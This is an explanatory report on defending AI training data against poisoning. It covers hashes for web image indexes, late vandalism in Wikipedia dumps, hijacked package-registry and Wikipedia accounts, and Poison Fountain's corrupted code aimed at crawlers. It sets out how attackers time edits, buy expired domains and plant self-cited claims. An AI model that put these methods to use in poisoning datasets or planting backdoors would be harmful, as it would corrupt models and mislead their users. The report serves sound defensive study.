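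COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes but no cryptographic ones. Perceptual hashes can catch crude replacements, such as an advert or a "picture not available" notice, but they are not secure against deliberate attacks. An attacker can alter a picture while keeping its perceptual hash close enough to the original to pass the check. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that perceptual hashes would preserve more of the data than cryptographic ones but "would not meaningfully prevent" the attacks they described.

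Loose comparisons of text have the same weakness. A comparison that ignores small spelling corrections will probably also ignore a change from "every year" to "every ten years" on the county's page about wells.

### Keeping full copies

The simplest defence, according to Carlini and colleagues, is to publish the files themselves, as the makers of the photo and video collection YFCC100M did. Innocent changes on the original websites then don't matter, but copyright and privacy rule out publishing most web images.

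Storage is the other obstacle. DataComp's largest pool, CommonPool, has 12.8 billion images, which take up 450 terabytes according to its download instructions. The addresses, captions and other basic data take up 3 terabytes. A SHA-256 code is 32 bytes long, so the codes for the whole pool need only about 0.4 terabytes. A large AI company can afford to store all the images, but many university groups can't.

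A developer can also keep a private copy and reuse it for later models instead of downloading the index again. This keeps out new changes, but the developer still has to check the first download, which may have happened years after the maker approved the images.

### Reviewing the items that changed

A developer can keep some changed files and drop others. The search for attacks in CC-3M narrowed a huge number of changed images to three domains by also checking whether each domain had a new registration. A person can investigate three domains in an afternoon. Developers could use the same checks to make routine decisions about changed files.

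| Hash | Other evidence | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | None needed | Keep |
| Differs | Same registration, picture looks the same | Keep, unless the source has special privileges |
| Differs | Same registration, picture looks different | Drop, or have a person check it against the caption |
| Differs | Domain registered since approval | Drop, unless the original owner confirms the change |

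A matching file is still the approved file, so it hasn't been tampered with since approval, even if the domain has a new owner. The second row carries the most risk because an intruder on an honest site could make small, deliberate changes that a person wouldn't notice, and a private sale might leave the registration unchanged. Dropping every file that fails the exact test is worthwhile for sources that the developer includes by name or repeats many times.

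If a reviewer accepts a changed file, they should record it as a new entry with its own hash and date, as the NSA guidance also recommends for updated data, and keep the old entry.

### Who publishes hashes

Few dataset makers published hashes before Carlini and colleagues warned them about split-view poisoning. Of the ten indexes in the original study, only FaceScrub and PubFig included hashes. Both are older collections of celebrity faces, and neither came with an official download program, so users relied on scripts written by others. The researchers examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to run that check separately.

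By the time the paper was published, six more of the ten had added SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Gadre and colleagues also released SHA-256 hashes for every image in CommonPool, citing the work on poisoning as their reason. But the indexes MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which came out in 2023 after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

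LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation behind the LAION indexes, describes its hashes differently in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*. It says it computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, in response to the study. Both accounts may be right, since a maker can publish several kinds of hash, but users need to know which kind they have. MD5 and SHA-1 are older functions, and researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same hash. This would be little help to someone who later bought a domain, because they would have to match a file that somebody else had made. But the person who supplied the original file could in principle have prepared such a pair, so SHA-256 is the better choice.

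Users should also check what a dataset's hashes are computed from. In a version of LAION-5B with translated captions, LAION describes the "Hash" column as a hash of the address and the caption. This hash can identify an entry, but it stays the same even if the picture at that address changes.

There is little evidence about whether newer datasets include hashes. LAION released a large video index, LAION-BVD, in August 2026. The announcement lists the addresses, captions, some metadata and the training code, but does not mention hashes. LAION's *Dataset Versions* describes the largest version as 1.3 billion addresses from Common Crawl, with no media files. The metadata might still include hashes, so a user should check the columns before downloading. Exact hashes would probably work less well for video than for pictures, because video platforms often re-encode their files and offer each one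 in several qualities. This is only one release, and there seems to be no survey of the indexes released in 2025 and 2026.

### What the download program does

Published hashes help only if the user's software compares them with the downloaded files. Most people download with img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the domains Carlini and colleagues bought. The researchers wrote an option for it that verifies SHA-256 hashes.

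According to the PyPI documentation for *img2dataset* 1.47.0, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads and saves it with the other metadata. It compares this hash with the published one only if the user turns on verification and names the index column that contains the published hashes. The documentation recommends verification for users who want to be "extra safe", but warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

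With the default settings, a user gets a record of what arrived but no protection from changed files. The user can still compare the record with the published hashes later without downloading anything again. The record is hard to recreate afterwards because the program normally shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels before saving it, and the hash of the smaller picture will never match the hash of the original.

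CommonPool's download script uses the same program, but the instructions don't specify whether the script turns verification on. To find out, a user would have to read the code or test the script with a file they had altered.

These settings still affect many people. LAION's page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face for the English part of its revised index showed 1,781 downloads in one month in spring 2026.

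### When the approved version was wrong

A matching hash is no evidence that the approved file was acceptable. In December 2023, for example, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B index contained 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. The images had passed LAION's filters when it built the index, so a user who checked hashes would have accepted any that were still online and unchanged. LAION withdrew the dataset the day the report came out.

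LAION had computed its hashes to prevent tampering, but it later also used them to find links to illegal images. Child-protection organisations gave LAION lists with about 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links. LAION compared these, along with further hashes from Stanford, with its own and removed 2,236 links without anyone opening the images. It published the cleaned index as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. Heise's *RE-LAION-5B*, a German news report, describes the LAION databases as containing a hash of each image file and its address. Exact matching finds only identical files, so a resized or recompressed copy of a known image could still be in the index.

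The date of the hash matters too. LAION assembled the index in summer 2022 and computed the hashes months later. If it downloaded the images again to do this, the hash of any image that had changed in between would match the altered version instead of the approved one. The hashes for LAION-400M have the same problem, since nobody saved the original files. Index makers can avoid it by computing each hash from the same file that their filters examine. Users of older indexes should assume that the hashes only detect changes made after they were computed.

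Users must also trust the list of hashes. Anyone who can edit the index can replace a hash to match an altered file, and a dishonest dataset maker could send different lists to different users. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, like the public logs of website certificates, so that users can confirm they all received the same list. Without such a log, a developer can at least hash the whole index file and compare the result with another user's.

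### Sources that are meant to change

For some sources, a change is often an improvement. Suppose the state lowers its safety limit for nitrate and the county corrects its page on wells. A strict check would reject the corrected page and accept only the outdated one. It might also reject the page if the county had changed only a menu or a telephone number, unless the maker had hashed just the main text.

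Most new material from news sites, wikis and software projects has no approved version to compare with. A maintainer can still hash the main text of each capture and compare the result with the previous capture's hash to find pages that need another look. Someone then has to judge the new version by its content and author.

A developer can use a hash to confirm that a Wikipedia snapshot arrived complete and unaltered, but the hash would still match if the snapshot contained a false drug dose from the start.

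## Using Wikipedia snapshots that may contain late vandalism

Wikipedia editors usually repair a vandalised article within an hour, but a developer who copied it before the repair still has the vandalised version. To find such errors, the developer has to check later edits to the page.

### Why developers use dumps

Wikipedia's snapshots are called dumps. According to *Wikimedia Downloads*, a page from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia, they contain the editable source of every page on the foundation's public wikis, with metadata. A dump saves a developer from requesting millions of pages one at a time, and Carlini and colleagues note that Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site. BERT's makers told anyone who wanted to reproduce their model to download the latest dump. Some Wikipedia pages still reach training sets through general web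 crawls, so a developer who cleans the dump may also have other copies to clean.

A dump contains each article as it stood when Wikimedia's software copied it. If the software copies an article in the few minutes before an editor removes a false drug dose, the dose stays in that dump permanently, because nobody corrects old dumps. Developers may train on it for years after the editor has fixed the live article. People who build smaller datasets from Wikipedia may never update them. Carlini and colleagues mention two such datasets, the question-and-answer collection WikiQA, with over 30,000 downloads, and the biography collection WikiBio, with over 19,000.

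Every dump probably contains some vandalism by accident. If editors undid 10,000 bad edits a day (an invented figure) and each lasted 2.5 hours on average, a dump would include about 1,000 that were still live when it was taken. Most of these errors are unrelated, and a single false document has little effect on what a model learns. Frontrunning poisoning is more worrying because one person could get many edits with the same purpose into the same dump.

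### How many articles were exposed

Carlini and colleagues studied this risk using only public records, without editing Wikipedia. They estimated how well an outsider could predict when the software would copy each article, and their predictions were mostly right to within about half an hour. To measure how long bad edits last, they searched edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for comments that usually accompany a revert, and timed the gap between each revert and the edit before it.

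| Time since the bad edit | Share that editors had not yet reverted |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | 10% |

Editors catch half of these edits almost immediately, but an edit that survives the first half hour often lasts much longer. The true delays are probably longer than the table shows. The researchers measured from the last edit before the revert, so if the vandalism was older than that edit, the gap they recorded was too short. The table also leaves out bad edits that nobody ever reverted.

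Carlini and colleagues used these measurements to estimate that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a dump. English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles at the time, so that would mean over 400,000 successful edits. They acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans would probably keep a real attacker well below this. The 6.5% is therefore more useful as an estimate of the average chance that one bad edit would end up in the dump.

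Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the weakness before they published, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. At the time, Carlini's team knew of no real case in which anyone had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset of Wikipedia text that developers often use for multilingual models. The share of articles that an attacker could have altered ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The share was higher than the English figure in 22 of the 35, mainly because outsiders could predict those dumps more precisely.

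A low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a language is safe. The researchers had less data for editions with few edits, so their cautious method produced very low estimates for some small ones, such as Slovak and Slovenian. They also couldn't get the dumps they needed for German, Chinese and Czech.

Wikipedia also tends to make up a larger share of the training text in other languages than in English. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

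### Random order and a waiting period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the way Wikimedia makes dumps. Under one, the software would copy articles in random order over a long period, so nobody could predict when it would reach a particular page. To be sure of success, an attacker would have to keep the bad edit in place for the whole period. The share of articles this protects is

1 − Δ / L

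where Δ is the average time editors take to undo a bad edit and L is the length of the copying period. Carlini and colleagues put Δ at 2.5 hours for English. With a copying period of 24 hours, the share is 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%.

This is probably close to the best case, because the average of 2.5 hours looks too low. If a tenth of reverts take more than a day, they alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves almost nothing for the rest. The formula also assumes that nobody uses other accounts to put the bad edit back. Random order doesn't reduce accidental vandalism, which already happens at unpredictable times.

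Under the other proposal, Wikimedia would copy the articles, hold the dump for a period such as a day, and add the corrections that trusted editors made in that time before releasing it. It would leave out everyone else's later edits, because an attacker could use them to remove good text or add more vandalism.

Suppose a dump contains 1,000 bad edits that editors will eventually revert. If Wikimedia waits five minutes, editors will have reverted 500 of them, leaving 500 in the dump. If it waits a day, they will have reverted 900, leaving 100. Waiting also removes accidental vandalism, and a day's delay matters little for text that developers may use for years.

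The NSA guidance recommends both measures to organisations that publish such collections. It advises users to choose only snapshots "verified by a trusted party", but it is unclear who that would be for Wikipedia. For now, developers probably have to check the snapshots themselves.

Both measures depend on an editor noticing the bad edit soon enough, and some articles and languages have few people watching them. If editors of a small Wikipedia took 12 hours on average to undo vandalism, a random order over 24 hours would protect only half the articles. If they usually took two days, the random order would protect almost none, and a one-day waiting period would end before most corrections arrived.

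Subtle edits are harder to deal with because an editor may see nothing wrong with them. Carlini and colleagues were especially concerned about gradual changes that seem valid to people but affect what a model learns. A longer wait doesn't help if every reviewer accepts the edit. The waiting period also relies on trusted editors, so someone who hijacked an editor's account could interfere with the corrections.

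### What Wikimedia has changed since 2023

Wikimedia has rebuilt much of the system that produces its dumps. *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, a page on Wikimedia's public work tracker, Phabricator, sets out the original design from around 2023. The new software records page changes in large tables as they happen and writes the dump files from those tables. According to *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, also on Phabricator, one set of files has the current version of each page and another has the full history.

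In January 2026, the foundation decided to publish the new files and to make all its dumps monthly, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It had previously made them twice a month, the schedule that the NSA guidance still describes. Making fewer dumps gives bad edits fewer chances to get into one, but an error in the newest dump now stays there for a month until the next dump replaces it.

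The change came without notice, and some users found out only when the mid-month dump didn't appear. A developer whose software expects two dumps a month should check that it hasn't been reusing an old file.

The old and new files are also easy to confuse. In January, an engineer said that Wikimedia was retiring only two groups of old text files and had no plans to remove a third, which contains articles without their discussion pages and is convenient for training. By August, the foundation was advising users on its download page to switch from the old text dumps to the new files, without mentioning an exception. The developer should therefore record each dump's date and which system produced it.

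The engineers' plans for the new files don't mention random order or a waiting period. The new system may have made the copying more or less predictable, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurements. The 6.5% estimate therefore applies to a method Wikimedia is replacing, and may be too high or too low for the new files.

Wikimedia has improved its checks for damaged downloads by using SHA-256 hashes instead of the older MD5 and SHA-1 for the new files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. The software publishes a wiki's list of hashes only after the whole export has succeeded, so if the list is missing, the dump isn't ready to use.

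A fault in the old system shows why developers need such checks. OloffTheMeta (2025), in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*, reported that a combined file of English articles had grown to about 75 gigabytes from the usual 25 or so. The accompanying hash files were also the wrong size. An engineer found that the separate parts were fine but the job to join them had run four times. The job had probably kept crashing and, each time it restarted, added the parts to an unfinished file instead of starting again. A developer who trained on the result without removing duplicates could have given Wikipedia about three times its intended weight. Comparing the file's size with the previous month's would catch this.

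The new tables have also had problems. In February 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* listed duplicate rows, duplicate page titles and doubts about how accurately the tables matched the wikis. One contributor also asked whether the system was missing page deletions. That would matter for training data because editors often delete hoax articles, and a dump that missed a deletion could still include the hoax.

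### Scores for risky edits

Wikimedia also sells a data service, Wikimedia Enterprise, for companies that reuse its content on a large scale. Its live feed sends each new version of an article with a revision number, the editor's name and comment, and several "credibility signals". The main one is revert risk, a model's estimate of how likely editors are to undo the edit. Others cover the quality of an article's references and whether it needs more.

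In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, the model gives an edit a 74% chance of being reverted. A user can accept the new version or wait for the next one, depending on how much risk they will tolerate. Waiting for the next version resembles the waiting period that Carlini and colleagues proposed, except that the user waits only when an edit looks risky.

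A high score doesn't necessarily mean vandalism. Wikimedia Enterprise gives another example from the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, in which an editor said they were trying to simplify one table cell. The model put the chance of a revert at about 72%. The edit may have been clumsy, or other editors may have disagreed with it, but it doesn't sound like an attempt to mislead anyone.

False alarms do little harm, though. Suppose a developer's snapshot includes 50,000 articles edited within the past day, and the model flags 5,000 of them. If only 500 of those edits are bad, nine out of ten warnings are wrong. But the developer responds to each warning by using the article's previous version, so a wrong warning loses only one recent edit. It therefore makes sense to flag edits even at fairly low scores. The feed gives only the previous version's number and length, so the developer has to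 fetch its text separately.

Wikimedia Enterprise's descriptions of the score do not include error rates, so the developer should test it on past edits whose outcome is known. A model that predicts reverts may also be least useful for detecting subtle falsehoods, which matter most. If editors seldom revert them, the model has few examples to learn from.

The signals come with every article in all of the service's products. A free account includes the snapshots and requests for single articles, so university groups can use the signals as well as large companies. In April 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise also added revert risk to its feeds for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts.

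### Comparing a dump with later edits

A developer can also wait and then look up which edits Wikipedia's editors reverted. Wikipedia keeps every version of a page, each with its own revision number. Debian's *Main Page*, an export from a wiki that runs on the same software, shows the record for one version, which contains the revision number, the number of the previous version, the time, the editor, a comment, the text and a hash of that text.

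The hashes make many reverts easy to find, as in this invented history of an article about a drug.

| Revision | Date and time | Hash of the text | What the editor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 3 May, 14:10 | A | Corrected a spelling mistake |
| 502 | 1 June, 09:00 | B | Changed the dose from 5 mg to 50 mg |
| 503 | 1 June, 09:10 | A | Restored the earlier text |

If the June dump contains revision 502, nothing in that dump shows that the dose is wrong. In the July history file, revision 503 has the same hash as 501, so an editor must have undone revision 502. The developer can then replace the text of 502 with that of 501.

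Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* describes a monthly updated record of every edit since 2001 that already marks reverted and reverting revisions, so developers don't need to compare hashes themselves. A developer can look up the dump's revision numbers in a later copy of this record and pick out those that editors have since reverted. The *Olmo 3* dump was from March 2023, so by the time the model came out, its developers could have used more than two years of corrections.

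The Community Data Science Collective (2026) publishes a free program, wikiq, that turns a dump into a table with one row per version. According to its documentation, each row gives the page's title at the time of the export, even for versions that predate a rename. The developer should therefore match versions by revision number instead of title. Revision numbers are unique only within one wiki, so the developer must also match the language edition.

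For a handful of important articles, querying the live site is simpler. KDE's *MediaWiki API help*, a copy of the manual for Wikipedia's software, describes commands that list a page's versions and compare any two of them.

Hashes detect a revert only when it restores an earlier version exactly. If an editor corrects the dose and rewrites another sentence in the same edit, the text gets a new hash, and the bad version may not count as reverted. For medical articles and other sensitive subjects, the developer could compare the dump's text with a version from a month later and have a person check any number that changed. Some reverts are mistakes or part of an argument between editors, but a developer who follows a mistaken one usually just gets a slightly older version of the page.

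The developer also needs to check the replacement version, because vandals sometimes make several edits in a row. One reasonable rule is to use the latest version that stood for at least a day without a revert. This provides most of the benefit of a waiting period, even if Wikimedia never introduces one.

### False text that lasts for months

These methods work only if an editor eventually notices the error. In 2026, Ron Stoner described how he had invented a world championship in the card game 6 Nimmt! and declared himself the winner. He put a press release about his victory on a website he had registered, then added a paragraph citing the website to the game's Wikipedia article. The paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until minutes after he published his account.

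The paragraph was therefore probably in around twenty dumps. Neither a one-day waiting period nor the rule that a version must stand for at least a day would have kept it out of any of them, and a developer who compared consecutive dumps would have found it unchanged. Survival is good evidence of accuracy only if someone who could recognise the error was reading the page.

The citation made the claim look better supported than it was, because Stoner had written both the claim on Wikipedia and the page cited for it. This is also a problem for the advice, in the NSA guidance and elsewhere, to trust web material more when it appears on many sites, because agreement between sites is evidence only if they got their information independently.

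Stoner asked several chatbots who the champion was, and reports more than one named him. The chatbots could search the web, so they may just have found the two pages. He expects models trained on the dumps to learn the claim too, but he didn't test this. One article seems unlikely to have much effect, but the risk would be greater if other websites copied the paragraph.

Investigators have also found unreliable sources in Wikipedia on a much larger scale. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, which DFRLab published with a Finnish research company in March 2025, counted 1,907 links to 162 of the Pravda network's sites across 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Common Crawl has also archived a large number of the network's articles.

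| Language edition | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| All 44 editions with links | 1,907 |

Russian and Ukrainian together account for 79% of the links. Bashkir, a language of central Russia, has 28, but its Wikipedia is tiny compared with the English one, so they make up a much larger share of its references.

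The study counted links, not false statements, and didn't measure how long each link had been there. An article can cite a propaganda site for a correct date, or as an example of propaganda. DFRLab sees signs of coordination, partly because biographies in several languages cite the network. But Wikipedia editors often translate articles and copy the references, which could produce the same pattern. Many of the links may come from editors who needed a source for a local event and used the first one they found.

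DFRLab also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about material from the network, and none warned about its origin. The answers don't show whether the material had reached the models through Wikipedia, other training data or a web search.

For errors like these, the developer has to check the references instead of the timing. The source text in a dump includes the web addresses that articles cite, so a program can search it for domains on a blocklist. This would find the Pravda links, and a person could then decide whether the sentences they support are sound. It wouldn't have found the invented championship, because nobody had any reason to put Stoner's website on a blocklist.

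Stoner suggests a test that might have caught the vandalism. It flags new text if its only outside source is a website whose domain was registered at about the time of the edit. The developer can find the two dates in the page's history and the domain's registration record. The test would also flag an honest edit about a new museum that cites only the museum's own website, so a person should read the flagged passages before the developer removes anything.

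## Noticing when a trusted account or site owner changes behaviour

Registration dates can expose a website that somebody set up to support a false claim. They don't help when an intruder publishes through an account on a long-established, reliable website, or when the owner who earned the trust begins to misuse it, because the domain's name, registration and hosting all stay the same.

Domain checks can miss a compromised account. Suppose someone steals the password of the county employee who updates the page on wells, and changes the advice on testing. The registration record will still show that the domain was created in 2004, and if the maintainer phones the county to ask whether it still runs the site, the county will truthfully say yes. Domain checks are even less informative on platforms such as Wikipedia or GitHub, where one registration covers the work of a huge number of account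 holders. The maintainer therefore has to judge whether what an account or owner does fits with what they did before.

### Hijacked accounts on software registries

Some of the most detailed reports of account takeover come from registries, the public collections from which programmers download ready-made code packages. The largest is npm, which serves JavaScript programmers and belongs to GitHub, which also hosts software projects.

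Someone began publishing altered packages from Josh Junon's npm account at around 13:00 UTC on 8 September 2025, according to fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*. A phishing email had tricked Junon, who helps maintain the packages, into giving away his login details. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that at least 18 packages were altered, together downloaded over two billion times a week. The added code was written to redirect cryptocurrency payments to the attackers.

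Charlie Eriksen, an outsider, noticed first. He works for Aikido, a Belgian security firm that scans new releases for malicious code. He wrote to Junon on the social network Bluesky about an hour after the releases began, and Junon publicly confirmed the takeover and apologised.

One of the packages was debug. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *debug@4.4.2 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), the bad version worked just like the one before it, apart from the added malware, so a programmer who only tested whether the package still worked would have found nothing wrong. npm removed the bad version the same day. Five days later the owner published a clean version, because companies that keep private copies of the registry might still have the bad one. A developer who had copied npm for training on 8 September might also still have it.

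On 14 September, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm spreading through npm via maintainers' accounts. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, counted over 500 altered packages in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub removed them and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the worm, as it explains in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

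Two further cases followed in March 2026. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx, two packages on the main Python registry, after a publishing credential leaked. The other case involved axios, an npm package with 101 million weekly downloads. In a report quoted by Openwall (2026), its lead maintainer says an attacker targeted him personally, obtained his npm credentials and used them to publish malicious versions.

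The axios intruder also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and, according to Datadog Security Labs, deleted warnings that users posted on the project's page. Another maintainer saw what was happening but couldn't shut out the hijacked account because it had more permissions than his. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the LiteLLM owner's account also closed a public warning as "not planned", and that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. A complaint that has been closed on a project's own page may therefore still be valid.

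### Whether altered code reached a model

All these reports concern the danger to people who run the software. Neither the debug advisory nor GitHub's account of the September attacks mentions training data, so neither shows whether any model was trained on the altered code.

If one did, the effect would probably be small. The malware does its damage when a computer runs it, but training only uses it as text. The 18 packages are far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. The worm altered more than 500 packages, but nobody wrote its code to teach a model anything, and the usual deduplication would probably remove most of the repeated text.

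Where the developer collects code also matters. Junon wrote that only his npm account was affected, and Eriksen told Krebs on Security that the attackers hadn't touched Junon's GitHub account. A developer who took the same projects from GitHub would have received the clean code. With axios, GitHub would have been a less certain source of clean code, because the intruder had both the npm and GitHub accounts.

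### What the registries have changed

Registries can see account changes that outsiders can't, such as a new email address. According to GitHub, npm has since June 2026 made its most influential accounts read-only for 72 hours whenever someone changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code. The delay gives the real owner a chance to notice a theft before the thief can publish, but it also means that an owner who has lost a phone has to wait three days to publish.

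Users can also wait before adopting new versions. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to the packages a project uses, has by default ignored ordinary new versions until they are three days old. A dataset maker could apply the same rule to code. npm removed the bad debug release on the day it came out, and the bad LiteLLM versions were gone within hours of FutureSearch's first report, so a three-day delay would have kept both out of a training set. Like the waiting period that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia, the delay works only if someone notices the problem before it ends.

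PyPI has dealt with a different weakness, which is that its accounts depend on email addresses whose domains can expire. If a maintainer's domain lapses and a stranger registers it, the stranger receives the maintainer's mail, including password reset messages. In *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), PyPI acknowledges that this happened to at least one of its projects in 2022.

PyPI now checks the status of every domain in its users' email addresses. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating addresses at that domain as verified and sends no password resets to them. In its announcement, PyPI mentions both a daily check and a 30-day interval, perhaps because a daily job checks each domain about once a month. Even a monthly check should normally catch a lapse before a stranger can register the domain.

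PyPI's first round of checks in June 2025 affected about 1,500 email addresses, and the total had passed 1,800 by 18 August, an increase of roughly 30 a week. A stranger might have been able to take over these addresses, but they do not represent attacks that PyPI stopped, and many may belong to people who no longer publish anything. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also have a second login step, so controlling the email address alone would not be enough to log in. Still, the check runs automatically and guards against a kind of takeover in which, PyPI says, most of the attacker's actions would look legitimate.

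PyPI acknowledges that its check doesn't detect a domain that passes to someone else without expiring, because PyPI assumes that both sides agreed to the transfer.

Dataset makers can't see which email addresses PyPI has stopped trusting, but they can check the contact addresses in their own records for lapsed domains. If the domain in a source's contact address has lapsed, a reply from that address no longer proves who controls the source.

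### Hijacked administrators on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers with extra powers, such as blocking other editors and locking pages. An intruder with those powers could in principle stop others from correcting a false statement until a snapshot had copied it.

*Administrator status restored to five accounts after emergency desysopping* (2007), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, reports that one vandal hijacked five administrators' accounts within about a week. One owner opened a second account to report the theft, but other editors disagreed about whether to believe him. They blocked the stolen account only after the intruder used it to upload an obscene image under a misleading name. The owner then proved his identity to one of Wikipedia's software developers and got the account back about five hours later, according to The Signpost (2018).

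In November 2015, a hacker took over two Wikipedia administrators' accounts to protest against Wikimedia's security. The Signpost's *Compromise of two administrator accounts prompts security review* (2015) describes how the hacker used each account to ask Wikipedia to remove that account's administrator powers.

These intruders all wanted to be noticed. An intruder who used an administrator's account to quietly change a drug dose might never have appeared in such reports, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often takeovers happen.

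Ordinary accounts are a larger but less serious problem. Bri, Kolbe and colleagues (2025) report in *35,000 user accounts compromised, locked in attempted credential-stuffing attack* that the Wikimedia Foundation locked 35,893 accounts in March 2025 after someone got into them with passwords stolen elsewhere. Apparently none of the accounts had a second login step. They don't say whether any belonged to administrators. The Foundation's log of its actions against accounts is public, and a dump records who made each edit, so a developer can look for text from accounts the Foundation later locked.

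None of these reports describes an effect on training data. A bad Wikipedia edit did reach an AI product in a confirmed case from November 2018. Someone put an explicit picture into the article on Donald Trump, and Apple's assistant Siri showed it to people who asked about him (The Independent, *Asking Siri for information about Donald Trump shows explicit image*). Siri had fetched the live article, so the picture did not come from training data.

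### People who earn trust before misusing it

When someone takes over an account or site, the real owner is usually available to object, but that safeguard is missing when the trusted owner does the damage.

The best-known example is XZ Utils, a file-compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements for about two years and became one of the project's maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a hidden way into some of the computers that installed them. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it in late March while investigating why logins on his test machines had become slow.

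An alert for a new device or email address would not have helped, because the releases came from someone authorised to make them. A three-day delay would also have failed, because the first bad version had been out for about a month when Freund found the problem. He found it by examining what the software did.

Some trusted Wikipedia accounts have also turned out to belong to banned users. In November 2023, The Signpost (2023) reported that an administrator had revealed that they were a former administrator banned in 2015. *Ruined temples for posterity to ponder over* (JPxG, 2024) describes another editor, who ran a program that corrected formatting on a large scale and also turned out to be a banned user. Editors can therefore work with someone for years, and even elect them to a position of trust, without knowing who they are. Neither report shows that these people planted false text.

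A long record of good work is still some evidence of good faith, because most people who build one are sincere. But the maintainer should also ask how many other people would have to approve a harmful change. A project in which two independent people review every release is safer than one that depends on a single maintainer with an excellent record. Many important projects can't meet that standard. Kevin Beaumont, a security writer quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that much of the world's software relies on very few, overworked people.

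### An archive that altered its own pages

Sometimes a site's owner changes course openly. Archive.today saves copies of web pages on request, and Wikipedia editors used it heavily to preserve the articles they cited. Its operator has never been publicly identified with certainty. Pixel Envy's *Wikipedia Deprecates Archive.today After Its Owner Seemingly Launched a Targeted DDoS Campaign* quotes Jani Patokallio, who writes a small blog, as saying that around 11 January 2026 the site started using its visitors' browsers to flood that blog with requests. Patokallio had written about who might be behind the archive.

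Mitchsavl, in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, traces what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Users of the forum Hacker News report the attack on the blog |
| 5 February | An editor raises it on Wikipedia |
| 7 February | Editors open a formal discussion |
| 18 February | Editors find that the operator has altered archived pages |
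| 20 February | English Wikipedia decides to remove its links to the site |

In the altered copies, the operator had replaced one of their own aliases with Patokallio's name. The decision affected more than 695,000 links on about 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. French Wikipedia followed, but an administrator refused a request to ban the site across all Wikimedia projects, because many wikis used it and only some had discussed it.

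Nothing about archive.today's domain had changed, so every check on its ownership would have passed. The attack was public for weeks before anyone showed that the archive's text was unreliable. During that time, a maintainer could have argued that a quarrel with a blogger had nothing to do with the accuracy of saved pages. Some Wikipedia editors made similar arguments, and one still objected afterwards that a single incident in unusual circumstances didn't show a general habit of tampering. Others worried about sources that survive only on archive.today.

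Mitchsavl answered that an operator who would alter pages in a personal dispute might do so again on a larger scale with an automated tool. That seems right for training data, where leaving the archive out does much less harm than it would to Wikipedia, because a developer can usually do without the particular page that an encyclopaedia needs to support a sentence.

A developer who needs an archived page can compare it with a copy in an unrelated archive, such as the Internet Archive, or with a hash of the original if somebody recorded one. If neither exists, the developer can't tell whether the page is genuine. An old capture date doesn't show that it is, because the operator could have altered the capture at any time before editors noticed.

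### Site owners who want to damage AI models

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in early January 2026, asks site owners to mislead AI crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the campaign gives site owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead to program code corrupted with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers write on the project's website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. One of them told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

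Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part, or how easily AI companies could filter out the material. The campaign aims to cause general damage, and experiments by Halder and colleagues suggest that such damage depends on the share of bad text in the training set. A few hundred participating sites would probably make little difference to a model trained on trillions of tokens, but they could matter more in a small collection of code on one subject.

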